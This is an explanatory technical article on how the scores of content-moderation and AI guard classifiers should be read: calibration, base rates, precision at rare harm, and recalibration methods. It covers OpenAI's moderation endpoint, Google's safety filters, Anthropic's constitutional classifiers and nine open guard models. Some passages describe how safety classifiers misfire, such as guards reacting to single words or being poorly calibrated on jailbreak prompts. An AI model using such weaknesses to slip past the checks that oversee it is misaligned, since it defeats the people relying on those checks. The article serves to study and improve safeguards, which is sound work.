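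Their solution was active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. OpenAI draws a large random sample of traffic, masks personal information and scores everything with the latest model. It then picks some items at random, some from those that score above a threshold in at least one category, and some from those that score close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. People label these items, and OpenAI trains a new model and repeats the process.

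In an experiment with active learning, each round scored 500,000 items and sent about 2,000 for labelling. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the items selected by active learning, compared with 0.09% of those selected at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% and 0.03%, respectively.

OpenAI also added synthetic text to the training data. It had GPT-3 write forum posts about self-harm from templates, and it used 69,000 synthetic examples to teach the model that naming a group of people isn't hateful in itself. The June 2026 document describes a similar mixture of real traffic, active learning, expert labels and synthetic data for the omni model.

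This can make scores too high, but it doesn't always. Picking a message because of its text doesn't change how likely that message is to be a violation, so a model that had learned the right probability for every possible message would be right on both the selected data and random traffic. Real models haven't learned this perfectly, and when a message contains little evidence either way, their scores tend towards the average rate of violations in their training data. For self-harm, the rate in the selected data was about 20 times the rate in random traffic. Adding synthetic violations can raise the average further.

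OpenAI could correct for this after training by fitting a recalibration curve on ordinary traffic. "Calibrated scores" may refer to such a step, but OpenAI hasn't described one. Even a curve that is accurate for OpenAI's own traffic might not be accurate for a homework helper or a crime fiction site.

### How developers read the scores

The thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives* describes a company that runs a support bot in Brazil and used to block every message the moderation endpoint flagged. The endpoint flagged a customer's message that the time clock hadn't registered some employees, giving it a violence score of 0.356. In Portuguese, the verb for clocking in also means "to beat". The developer then decided to block only messages that scored above 0.5. Another user in the thread got a score of about 0.35 for "respond in the style of the simpsons".

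These mistakes aren't evidence of bad calibration. If the scores are calibrated, about 64% of messages that score 0.356 are harmless, so flagging messages with that score will be wrong more often than right. Flagging them may still be sensible, because by the rule F / (F + M), a threshold of 0.35 is correct when a miss is nearly twice as bad as a false alarm. The developer's new cutoff of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. For a bot that answers questions about time clocks, the cutoff could reasonably be even higher.

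The developer who posted the image scores also considered a cutoff of 0.5, and asked whether a sexual score above that meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Even a calibrated score wouldn't show how explicit an image is.

Software built on the endpoint can pass these misunderstandings on. Mozilla's any-guardrail provides a common interface to moderation tools, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* calls the scores calibrated probabilities. OpenAI makes that claim about its omni model, but the page also lists an older text-only model as supported. The page credits the calibration method to Markov and colleagues, but their paper contains no method for calibrating scores. It uses "calibration" to mean meetings where annotators went over difficult cases.

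The software then keeps only the highest of the 13 scores and by default rejects anything above 0.5. Even if every score were perfectly calibrated, the highest could understate the probability that the content violates at least one category. Suppose a text has a 0.4 chance of being hateful and a 0.4 chance of being sexual. The chance that it is at least one of these lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on how much the two overlap, so a text that is more likely than not to break a rule can pass. Raising the cutoff won't help the Brazilian company, because any-guardrail also rejects everything that OpenAI flags.

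Researchers also call these scores probabilities. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's guard model, describes OpenAI's output as a probability score for each category, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) calls the omni scores output probabilities. In the second paper, the label has little effect on ranking measures such as AUROC.

### Probability and severity at Google

Google's text moderation service returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of 16 categories. Google's *Moderate text* explains that the number reflects the likelihood that the text belongs to the category. Some categories, such as Health, Finance and Legal, are merely topics that a business might consider sensitive, so even a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 for Finance doesn't indicate harm.

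The page distinguishes probability from severity with two example sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe.

To use invented numbers, suppose the punch sentence has a 0.6 probability of being a violation and the slashing sentence has a 0.3 probability. If they are violations, letting the punch through does 1 unit of harm to readers and letting the slashing through does 10. Blocking either sentence when it is harmless does 2 units of harm.

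| | Punched | Slashed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cost if a violation gets through | 1 | 10 |
| Expected cost of allowing | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Expected cost of blocking | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Cheaper choice | Allow | Block |

The sentence about the slashing is half as likely to be a violation as the one about the punch, but its expected harm is five times as high. No single probability threshold can block the slashing and allow the punch, because the punch has the higher probability. The operator needs either a separate threshold for each level of severity or an estimate of severity to multiply by the probability.

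The safety filters for Gemini, Google's family of language models, work differently depending on where a developer uses it. In the Gemini API, the filters block on probability, not severity, according to Google's *Safety settings*. On Google Cloud, the filters return both a probability score and a severity score. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two methods, one using both scores and one using only probability. The first is the default in code, but the Cloud console offers only the second. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists both kinds of rating for current models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

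Google sorts each score into four levels, from negligible to high, and developers choose the level at which blocking starts. In Google's wording of the rule for code, "block only high" stops a response if its probability or severity is high. If the slashing is rated high in severity and the punch is not rated high on either score, this setting produces the same decisions as the table.

But the rule doesn't multiply the two scores, so it would also block an equally severe sentence with a 1% chance of being a violation. Allowing that sentence has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 1.98 for blocking it. A developer could multiply the scores instead, but Google's documentation doesn't define a severity of 0.8 as twice as bad as 0.4.

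The names of the levels can't replace calibration data. In one of Google's sample outputs, a response with a probability score of 0.229 for sexually explicit content is labeled "negligible". If that score were calibrated, about 23% of responses with that score would be sexually explicit, and few operators of a children's app would consider that rate negligible.

OpenAI's endpoint has no severity score, though a few of its categories, such as graphic violence, are for more severe cases. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested whether its self-harm scores could be used to measure severity. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from passing mentions with no sign of personal risk up to attempts and imminent danger. The scores separated the upper two levels from the lower two with an F1 of 0.860, a measure that combines precision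 and recall and has a maximum of 1.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the upper levels made up 335 of the 516 posts and calling every post severe would have given an F1 of 0.79. The average F1 fell to 0.395 when the scores were used to recover all four levels, and too many posts ended up in the most severe level. Language models given the psychiatrist's definitions in their prompts reached 0.562, perhaps partly because the same psychiatrist wrote the prompt and labelled the posts.

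Better calibration wouldn't solve this problem. A post by someone researching methods and a post by someone who has just taken pills can both be near-certain cases of self-harm content. A calibrated score should then be close to 1 for both, even though only the second person needs emergency care.

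## The same classifier when harmful content is rare

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful messages (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Together, these rates describe its operating point, which is its performance at the threshold the operator has chosen. The table shows the results for a million messages, first in a balanced mix like that of many benchmarks and then where harmful messages are rarer. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

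| Share harmful | Harmful messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

In the last row, more than nine flags in ten are wrong, although the classifier is the same. The last two rows each have about 10,000 false alarms because nearly all messages are harmless in both, but the last row has only a tenth as many harmful messages. At the 0.017% rate that Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats, this classifier's precision would be about 1.5%.

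A flag with 8% precision can still be useful. A moderator who reads the 10,890 flagged messages finds 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones, and would have to read about 900,000 random messages to find as many. Automatically blocking every flagged message is harder to justify, because under the cost rule it makes sense only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How strong a flag has to be

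This arithmetic is simpler in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem then says

odds that a flagged message is harmful = base-rate odds × (recall / false-positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the classifier flags a harmful message than a harmless one. Here it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a flagged message is harmful are 90/99, or about 0.91, which corresponds to the 48% probability in the table.

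Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, solves the same equation for the likelihood ratio. To reach a precision of at least α at a base rate of π, a flag needs

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier must flag harmful messages at 99 times the rate it flags harmless ones for half of its flags to be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the rate must be 891 times as high. If only 0.1% of messages are harmful, the rate must be 999 times as high for even half of the flags to be correct.

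Pollanen writes about the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be violent if released before trial. Violent re-arrest rates are mostly between 2 and 5%. At a rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct, and Pollanen estimates from published evaluations that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. The equation has long been standard in medicine, as Pollanen acknowledges. It holds for any yes-or-no flag, including one that a human raises.

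In moderation, precision therefore depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100, while halving the false-positive rate doubles it. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a classifier that catches every harmful message can flag no more than about one in a thousand harmless messages if at least half its flags are to be correct.

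Recalibration can't raise the ratio. Pollanen proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, provided the threshold moves with the scores, because the same messages stay above it. Isotonic regression has flat steps, which remove some thresholds without adding better ones. An operator can often get a higher ratio by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more harm. Recalibration can still replace a misleading score with an accurate probability of harm.

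### Correcting a single score

When only the base rate has changed, the honest score follows from the old one by a short calculation. Let s be a score that was calibrated at a base rate of π. By Bayes' theorem, its odds are

s / (1 − s) = [π / (1 − π)] × L

where L is how much more common this score is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. Now suppose the base rate changes to π′ and L stays the same. The new odds are [π′ / (1 − π′)] × L. Dividing one equation by the other removes L and leaves

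new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For example, suppose a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 50% gives a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9. If the base rate falls to 1%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/99. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives new odds of 1/11, so the corrected probability is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
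|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The 0.21 in the second row is the earlier estimate for Perspective on a forum where 10% of comments are toxic.

A calibrated score's logit is the logarithm of its odds, so the correction adds the same constant to every logit. If the share of harmful content falls from 50% to 1%, that constant is about −4.6. The logit of the threatening message from the first section would drop from 2.2 to −2.4, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.083. Like squaring the scores, this correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

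The formula works only if the score was calibrated at the old base rate, and it can turn small calibration errors into large ones. Suppose a classifier returns 0.99 for messages that are harmful 90% of the time in a balanced test set, an error of 0.09. At a base rate of 1%, the formula converts the 0.99 to 0.5, but the correct probability is 0.083.

The other condition is that L stays the same in the new traffic. Harmful messages have to look like those in the old traffic, and so do harmless ones, so that only their proportions differ. Statisticians call this label shift, and it is rarely more than an approximation. For instance, if a test set has mostly open threats and a forum has mostly coded ones, a low score is stronger evidence of harmlessness in the test set than on the forum.

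### Estimating an unknown base rate

An operator usually doesn't know the new base rate either, but can estimate it from unlabelled traffic if label shift holds.

The simplest uses the share of messages the classifier flags, q. Those flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

q = π′ × recall + (1 − π′) × false-positive rate

and solving for the base rate gives

π′ = (q − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

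If the classifier from the start of this section flags 18,900 messages in a million, the estimated share of harmful messages is (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops this approach for any number of classes. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, but its recall and false-positive rate must be known and must stay the same in the new traffic.

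*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a way to estimate the base rate from the scores themselves. The method starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score with the odds formula, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

Suppose a classifier returns only 0.9 or 0.1 and was calibrated at a base rate of 50%. In new traffic, 180 of every 1,000 messages score 0.9 and 820 score 0.1, so the raw scores average 0.244. Correcting the raw scores for a base rate of 0.244 lowers the average to 0.162. Repeating the correction with each new average as the base rate gives 0.132, then 0.117, and the average eventually settles at 0.1. At that base rate, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.5 and 0.1 into about 0.012, and the corrected scores also average 0.1. The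 method assumes both calibrated scores and label shift.

Both methods become fragile when harm is rare. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1% and the operator believes the classifier's false-positive rate is 1%. If the false-positive rate is actually 1.2%, the first method gives an estimate of 0.32%, more than three times the true base rate, and if it is actually 0.8%, the estimate is below zero. Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough to get the base rate within 10% of its true value would take over a million labelled harmless examples. Labelling 100,000 random messages would give about the same precision, since roughly 100 of them would be harmful, give or take 10.

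A change in the harmless traffic can make both methods wrong. In the example with two scores, there might be no harmful messages, only a new topic that makes 18% of harmless messages score 0.9. The scores would be the same and the estimate would still be 10%, so distinguishing the two situations requires labels.

### Base rates in practice

Published base rates from real traffic are scarce. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), from Cisco AI Defense, reports a harassment rate of 0.88% in production traffic. Berlin and Swanda needed this rate because their sample of 200 suspected cases and 1,000 likely negatives per category contained far more harassment than real traffic. At 0.88%, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 44%.

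Berlin and Swanda don't explain how they decided which production conversations were harassment. If the 0.88% comes from an automatic classifier's flags, it includes false alarms and isn't a true base rate.

The base rate also depends on how harm is defined. Berlin and Swanda write that small differences in definition can change flag rates by an order of magnitude. They had language models label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition of harassment and then with a document of over 300 lines with rules for edge cases such as fiction and criticism of public figures. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether there was harassment in an estimated 47 of every 1,000 conversations, so at least one of them must have found it in more than 2% of conversations. With the long document, they disagreed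 in 1.5 of every 1,000. A base rate from one provider is therefore little use for correcting another provider's scores if their annotators followed different definitions.

### A commercial service at assumed base rates

An operator without a measured base rate can at least calculate precision for several plausible ones. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, did this for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. The test set has 2,332 messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. Language models wrote them in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Many of the harmless ones, such as a bank's genuine warning or a friendly bet, closely resemble harmful ones. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended an action, such as sending it to a moderator.

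The table gives the English results in per cent. The last three columns give cautious lower figures for precision, which Tuzhykov calculated from the low end of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the high end of the interval for the false-positive rate.

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | At 1% harmful | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App fraud | 84.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.5 | 55.7 | 72.7 |
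| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1 | 1.7 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 61.8 |
| Social engineering | 92.5 | 4.3 | 95.7 | 8.3 | 32.1 | 49.9 |
| Romance scams | 85.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 73.3 |
| Gambling harm | 85.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 73.4 |
| Bullying | 89.1 | 1.7 | 98.1 | 11.9 | 41.4 | 59.9 |

With the observed rates instead of the cautious ones, precision for the three categories with false alarms rises to 18–36% at a base rate of 1%, 53–74% at 5%, and 71–86% at 10%.

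The observed precision of 100% at any base rate in the other three categories is unreliable because each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases. Finding no false positives in so few cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.2%. With a recall of 85% and a base rate of 1%, at least half the flags are correct only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.86%. To support a rate that low with the same kind of confidence interval, a test would need about 440 harmless cases in the category and no false positives. For a base rate of 0.1%, it would need about 4,500.

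The service's recall also varied with who wrote the message. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from bystanders about ongoing harm. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings that the service offers for such cases, so the gap may be smaller with them. Still, two platforms where bullying is equally common could see different recall if bystanders write most of the harmful messages on one and bullies write most of them on the other. The odds formula assumes that the mix of writers stays the same.

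The study may overstate the service's recall. Recall was 93.6% on harmful text written by Claude but 67.9% on text from Qwen, which Tuzhykov used only for a small control set with 28 harmful cases. None of the text was written by people. The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases were deliberately difficult. A firm engaged by the vendor paid for the study, though the vendor could only correct factual errors in the manuscript.

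### Harmless traffic also varies

Tuzhykov's harmless cases were hard by design, but harmless messages on some real services are hard too. One example comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic trained language models to screen prompts and replies for information about chemical weapons. Other language models generated the training data by following a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. An early prototype for a wider range of weapons blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The later chemical-weapons version was much more selective, and Sharma and colleagues measured how often it blocked several kinds of harmless content.

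The classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. When Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the chatbot itself refused.

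The last column below assumes that the classifiers catch 95% of harmful requests, that 0.1% of messages are harmful, and that everything they blocked in these tests was harmless.

| Harmless content | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% | 20% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% | 6% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% | 3% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26% | 0.4% |

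The base rate is the same in every row, so the odds formula would not change the scores. Yet the precision in the first row is more than 50 times that in the last.

Even a minority of GPQA-level questions can mislead an operator. If a tenth of the messages to a study-help service were as difficult as GPQA, the rest were like ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and none were harmful, the classifiers would flag about 2.9% of messages. An operator who assumed the 0.38% false-positive rate would then estimate that 2.7% of messages were about chemical weapons.

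Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes on hard questions mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at equal resistance to attack, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's next design. A linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute, reads the chatbot's internal activations during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two classifiers' logits determines the outcome. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, this system flagged 0.05% of queries.

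That is far below 0.38%, but most of the improvement may not come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. A single-classifier system set to the same 0.1% refused 0.038%. So flag rates at the same thresholds can differ even between two large collections of everyday chatbot conversations, and the size of the difference depends on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

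The 0.05% includes both correct flags and false alarms, so false alarms are rare, but the share of flags that are correct (the precision) can't be calculated from it alone. Precision depends on how many real attempts to get weapons information the traffic contains. If the system correctly flags one query in 100,000, its precision is 2%, and if it correctly flags one in 10,000, its precision is 20%.

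When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05% of queries, because a session can include many queries and the newer classifiers also screen for cyberattacks and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead.

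Fable 5's biology classifiers worked more like a topic filter than a detector of harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. When a miss could do that much harm, it makes sense to block even queries that are unlikely to be harmful. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of biology queries sent to a less capable model by about 85%. If nearly all of them were sent there before, perhaps 15% still are, some of them because Anthropic restricts professional research on subjects such as virology. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require knowing which queries were harmless.

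Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards step in about 60% less often during a session with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. Flagging a request to find one was correct under the old rules but would be a false alarm under the new ones, even if the classifier gave the request the same score.

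## Nine guard models: measured overconfidence and attempts to correct it

Correcting a score for a new base rate works only if the score was calibrated at the old one. Most published guard models are miscalibrated on public benchmarks, and the standard recalibration methods improve some models and make others worse.

### How "safe" and "unsafe" become a number

Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, takes as input a list of prohibited content categories followed by the conversation to classify. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a category if the output is "unsafe". As in the first section, the score comes from the softmax over those two words. With logits of 5.0 for "safe" and 3.0 for "unsafe", p(unsafe) is 0.12 and the verdict is "safe" with a confidence of 0.88.

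Leaving out every token except "safe" and "unsafe" can hide how likely the model was to write something else. The same score of 0.12 could come from a model with about a 70% chance of writing "safe", a 10% chance of writing "unsafe" and a 20% chance of writing something else. A guard fine-tuned to answer with one of two words should rarely give other tokens that much probability, but a general chatbot given the same job might.

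The words also differ between guards. Some answer "yes" or "no", others "harmful" or "unharmful".

### Nine guards on twelve data sets

In the first broad check, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards. They computed ECE from each guard's confidence in its own verdict, using 15 bins. All nine guards judge chatbot responses, and six also judge prompts: three versions of Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu and colleagues left out commercial services because those services' scores couldn't simply be read as probabilities.

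The table gives ECE in per cent, with the lowest and highest result on any one data set in brackets.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 (8.0–50.5) | 26.1 (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
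| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

Even the best averages, 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, are poor. The ranges are wide partly because the data sets differ so much. Two of the prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, while about 13% of the prompts are harmful in ToxicChat, a set of real messages to an online chatbot. Each set also has its own definition of harm, so a guard that confidently applies its own policy looks overconfident on text labelled under a different one.

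Liu and colleagues plotted the confidences of four guards on one set of prompts. Most confidences from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 90 and 100%, while those from Aegis Permissive were less extreme. In an appendix, they describe six of the nine guards as overconfident, all except the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge.

The Llama Guard models are overconfident mostly in their "safe" verdicts. On the WildGuardMix prompts, 44% of which are harmful, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Its scores for "unsafe" were therefore too low on average, whereas Perspective's toxicity scores were too high. On ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer, the direction of the error could easily be different.

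### High F1, high calibration error

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety training. The guards' ECE was between 34.9% and 69.3% when they classified these prompts, and between 12.1% and 30.8% when they classified the responses. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because the prompts are further from the guards' training data than the responses are. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, at least for the Llama Guard models, whose ECE was lowest on the longest prompts.

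WildGuard had the 34.9% ECE and an F1 of 92.8%. A guard can have both, because F1 depends only on the verdicts. If both figures come from the same verdicts, most of this ECE must be underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Confidence can't exceed 1, so within a bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong verdicts. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points, and the other 21.5 or more come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. WildGuard would then have recognised most of the attacks but given many of them scores not far above 0.5, and an operator who blocked only at 0.9 would have let those through.

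The guards' calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one chatbot's responses generalise badly to others. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a guard. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is due to chance.

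### Possible causes

A common explanation for the overconfidence is that guards are trained on hard labels, which mark each example as safe or unsafe even where annotators disagreed. *ProbGuard* (2026) argues that discrete labels keep a guard from producing calibrated risk estimates. One remedy is label smoothing, which means training on targets such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies this method in language models generally. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites work on images in which training on individual annotators' judgements gave better calibration than training on a single combined label.

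Hard labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because training on them can also improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three general-purpose Qwen3 models to moderate prompts, using 500 examples with hard labels from OpenAI's moderation test set. The smallest model's ECE fell from 16.2% to 3.5% on the remaining examples and from 23.0% to 11.9% on XSTest, a different set of prompts. The larger models improved as well.

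This fits the theory from the first section that a network becomes overconfident once it has more or less memorised its examples. Training on 500 examples may have ended before that point. It is not known whether the nine guards passed that point, because nobody has retrained them with softer labels or less training and compared the results.

Yaldiz and colleagues found a clearer cause in models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. They trained the same models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. This gave the highest accuracy on OpenAI's test set, but ECE stayed between 10.7% and 12.2%. Even before training, between 94.6% and 99.8% of sampled verdicts on moderation prompts had a probability above 0.99, so the models produced too few cautious verdicts for training to favour them.

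To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different prompt that had led to the opposite verdict. The verdict changed in at least 92% of the moderation cases, and the model still gave the new verdict a probability near 1. For these models, then, the probability of the verdict measures how clearly the reasoning points to it. It doesn't include doubt about the content, which arises earlier, in the reasoning.

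Liu and colleagues tested how sensitive each guard was to single words by giving it a prompt containing only one space, then one containing only the word "unsafe".

| Guard | p(safe) for a space | p(safe) for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
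| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The word changed the verdicts of only two of the six guards, Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive, but it substantially raised the odds of "unsafe" for all six. It multiplied those odds by about 4 for Aegis Defensive and by about 17 for WildGuard, which still called the prompt safe.

Real sentences can set off the same reaction. In *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. In *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), guards received a prompt a few words at a time, and several guards' scores jumped to near-certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, whatever the rest of the prompt said. Scores that jump like this are probably too extreme, but none of these tests measured how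 much of the nine guards' ECE comes from such jumps.

The third suspected cause is the prompt's influence on how the models score responses. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked the Llama Guard models to classify the response. A blank response is harmless, but the models gave "safe" an average probability of only 16 to 29% after the unsafe prompts, compared with 62 to 63% after the safe ones.

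Lek and colleagues confirmed this with 250 harmless responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for the newer Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The switch made no difference for ShieldGemma, a Google guard with separate instructions for prompts and responses.

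Liu and colleagues say that this habit can increase miscalibration, but judging by the guards in the newer study, it probably isn't the main source. ShieldGemma never made the mistake, yet all three of its sizes had an ECE above 20% on both of the large response sets that Lek and colleagues used. Qwen3Guard, which made it most often, stayed below 12%.

### Four ways to adjust the score

The four usual corrections all change the difference between the two logits, z = z_unsafe − z_safe, and then apply the sigmoid function σ. In the worked example, z = 3.0 − 5.0 = −2.0.

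**Temperature scaling** divides by a positive number T:

p = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5 but leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. With T = 2, the example score becomes σ(−1.0) = 0.27. The operator picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

**Platt scaling**, which dates from 1999, fits two numbers to the labelled examples:

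p = σ(a × z + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0. Including b matters for a guard that leans towards one verdict. Dividing by T only moves such a guard's scores towards 0.5, while a positive b moves them all towards "unsafe". With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the example becomes σ(−0.4) = 0.40.

**Contextual calibration** needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a space or "N/A", and treats the resulting score c as the guard's built-in bias. Dividing the probability of each label by its probability for the blank input, and rescaling so that the two add up to 1, gives

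p = σ(z − log(c / (1 − c)))

If the blank input scores 0.1 for "unsafe", the example goes from 0.12 to 0.55 and the verdict changes.

**Batch calibration** does the same with the guard's average score m over a batch of unlabelled messages:

p = σ(z − log(m / (1 − m)))

With an average of 0.2, the example becomes 0.35.

The last two formulas are the base-rate correction from the previous section in another form. Contextual calibration treats c as the old base rate and 50% as the new one, and batch calibration treats m the same way as c. Both therefore push the scores towards an even split of safe and unsafe verdicts. That may suit a balanced benchmark, but it is the wrong target for traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful.

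### What helped and what hurt

Liu and colleagues tested three of the methods. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applied it to every other data set. For contextual calibration, they used a space as the content-free input, and for batch calibration, they used the whole test set as the batch. The table shows how many guards had a lower average ECE afterwards, and the largest changes in percentage points.

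| Method | Judging | Guards improved | Largest drop in ECE | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Prompts | 4 of 6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | Responses | 8 of 9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Contextual | Prompts | 5 of 6 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Contextual | Responses | 2 of 9 | 7.1 | 21.9 |
| Batch | Prompts | 0 of 6 | – | 6.9 |
| Batch | Responses | 5 of 9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

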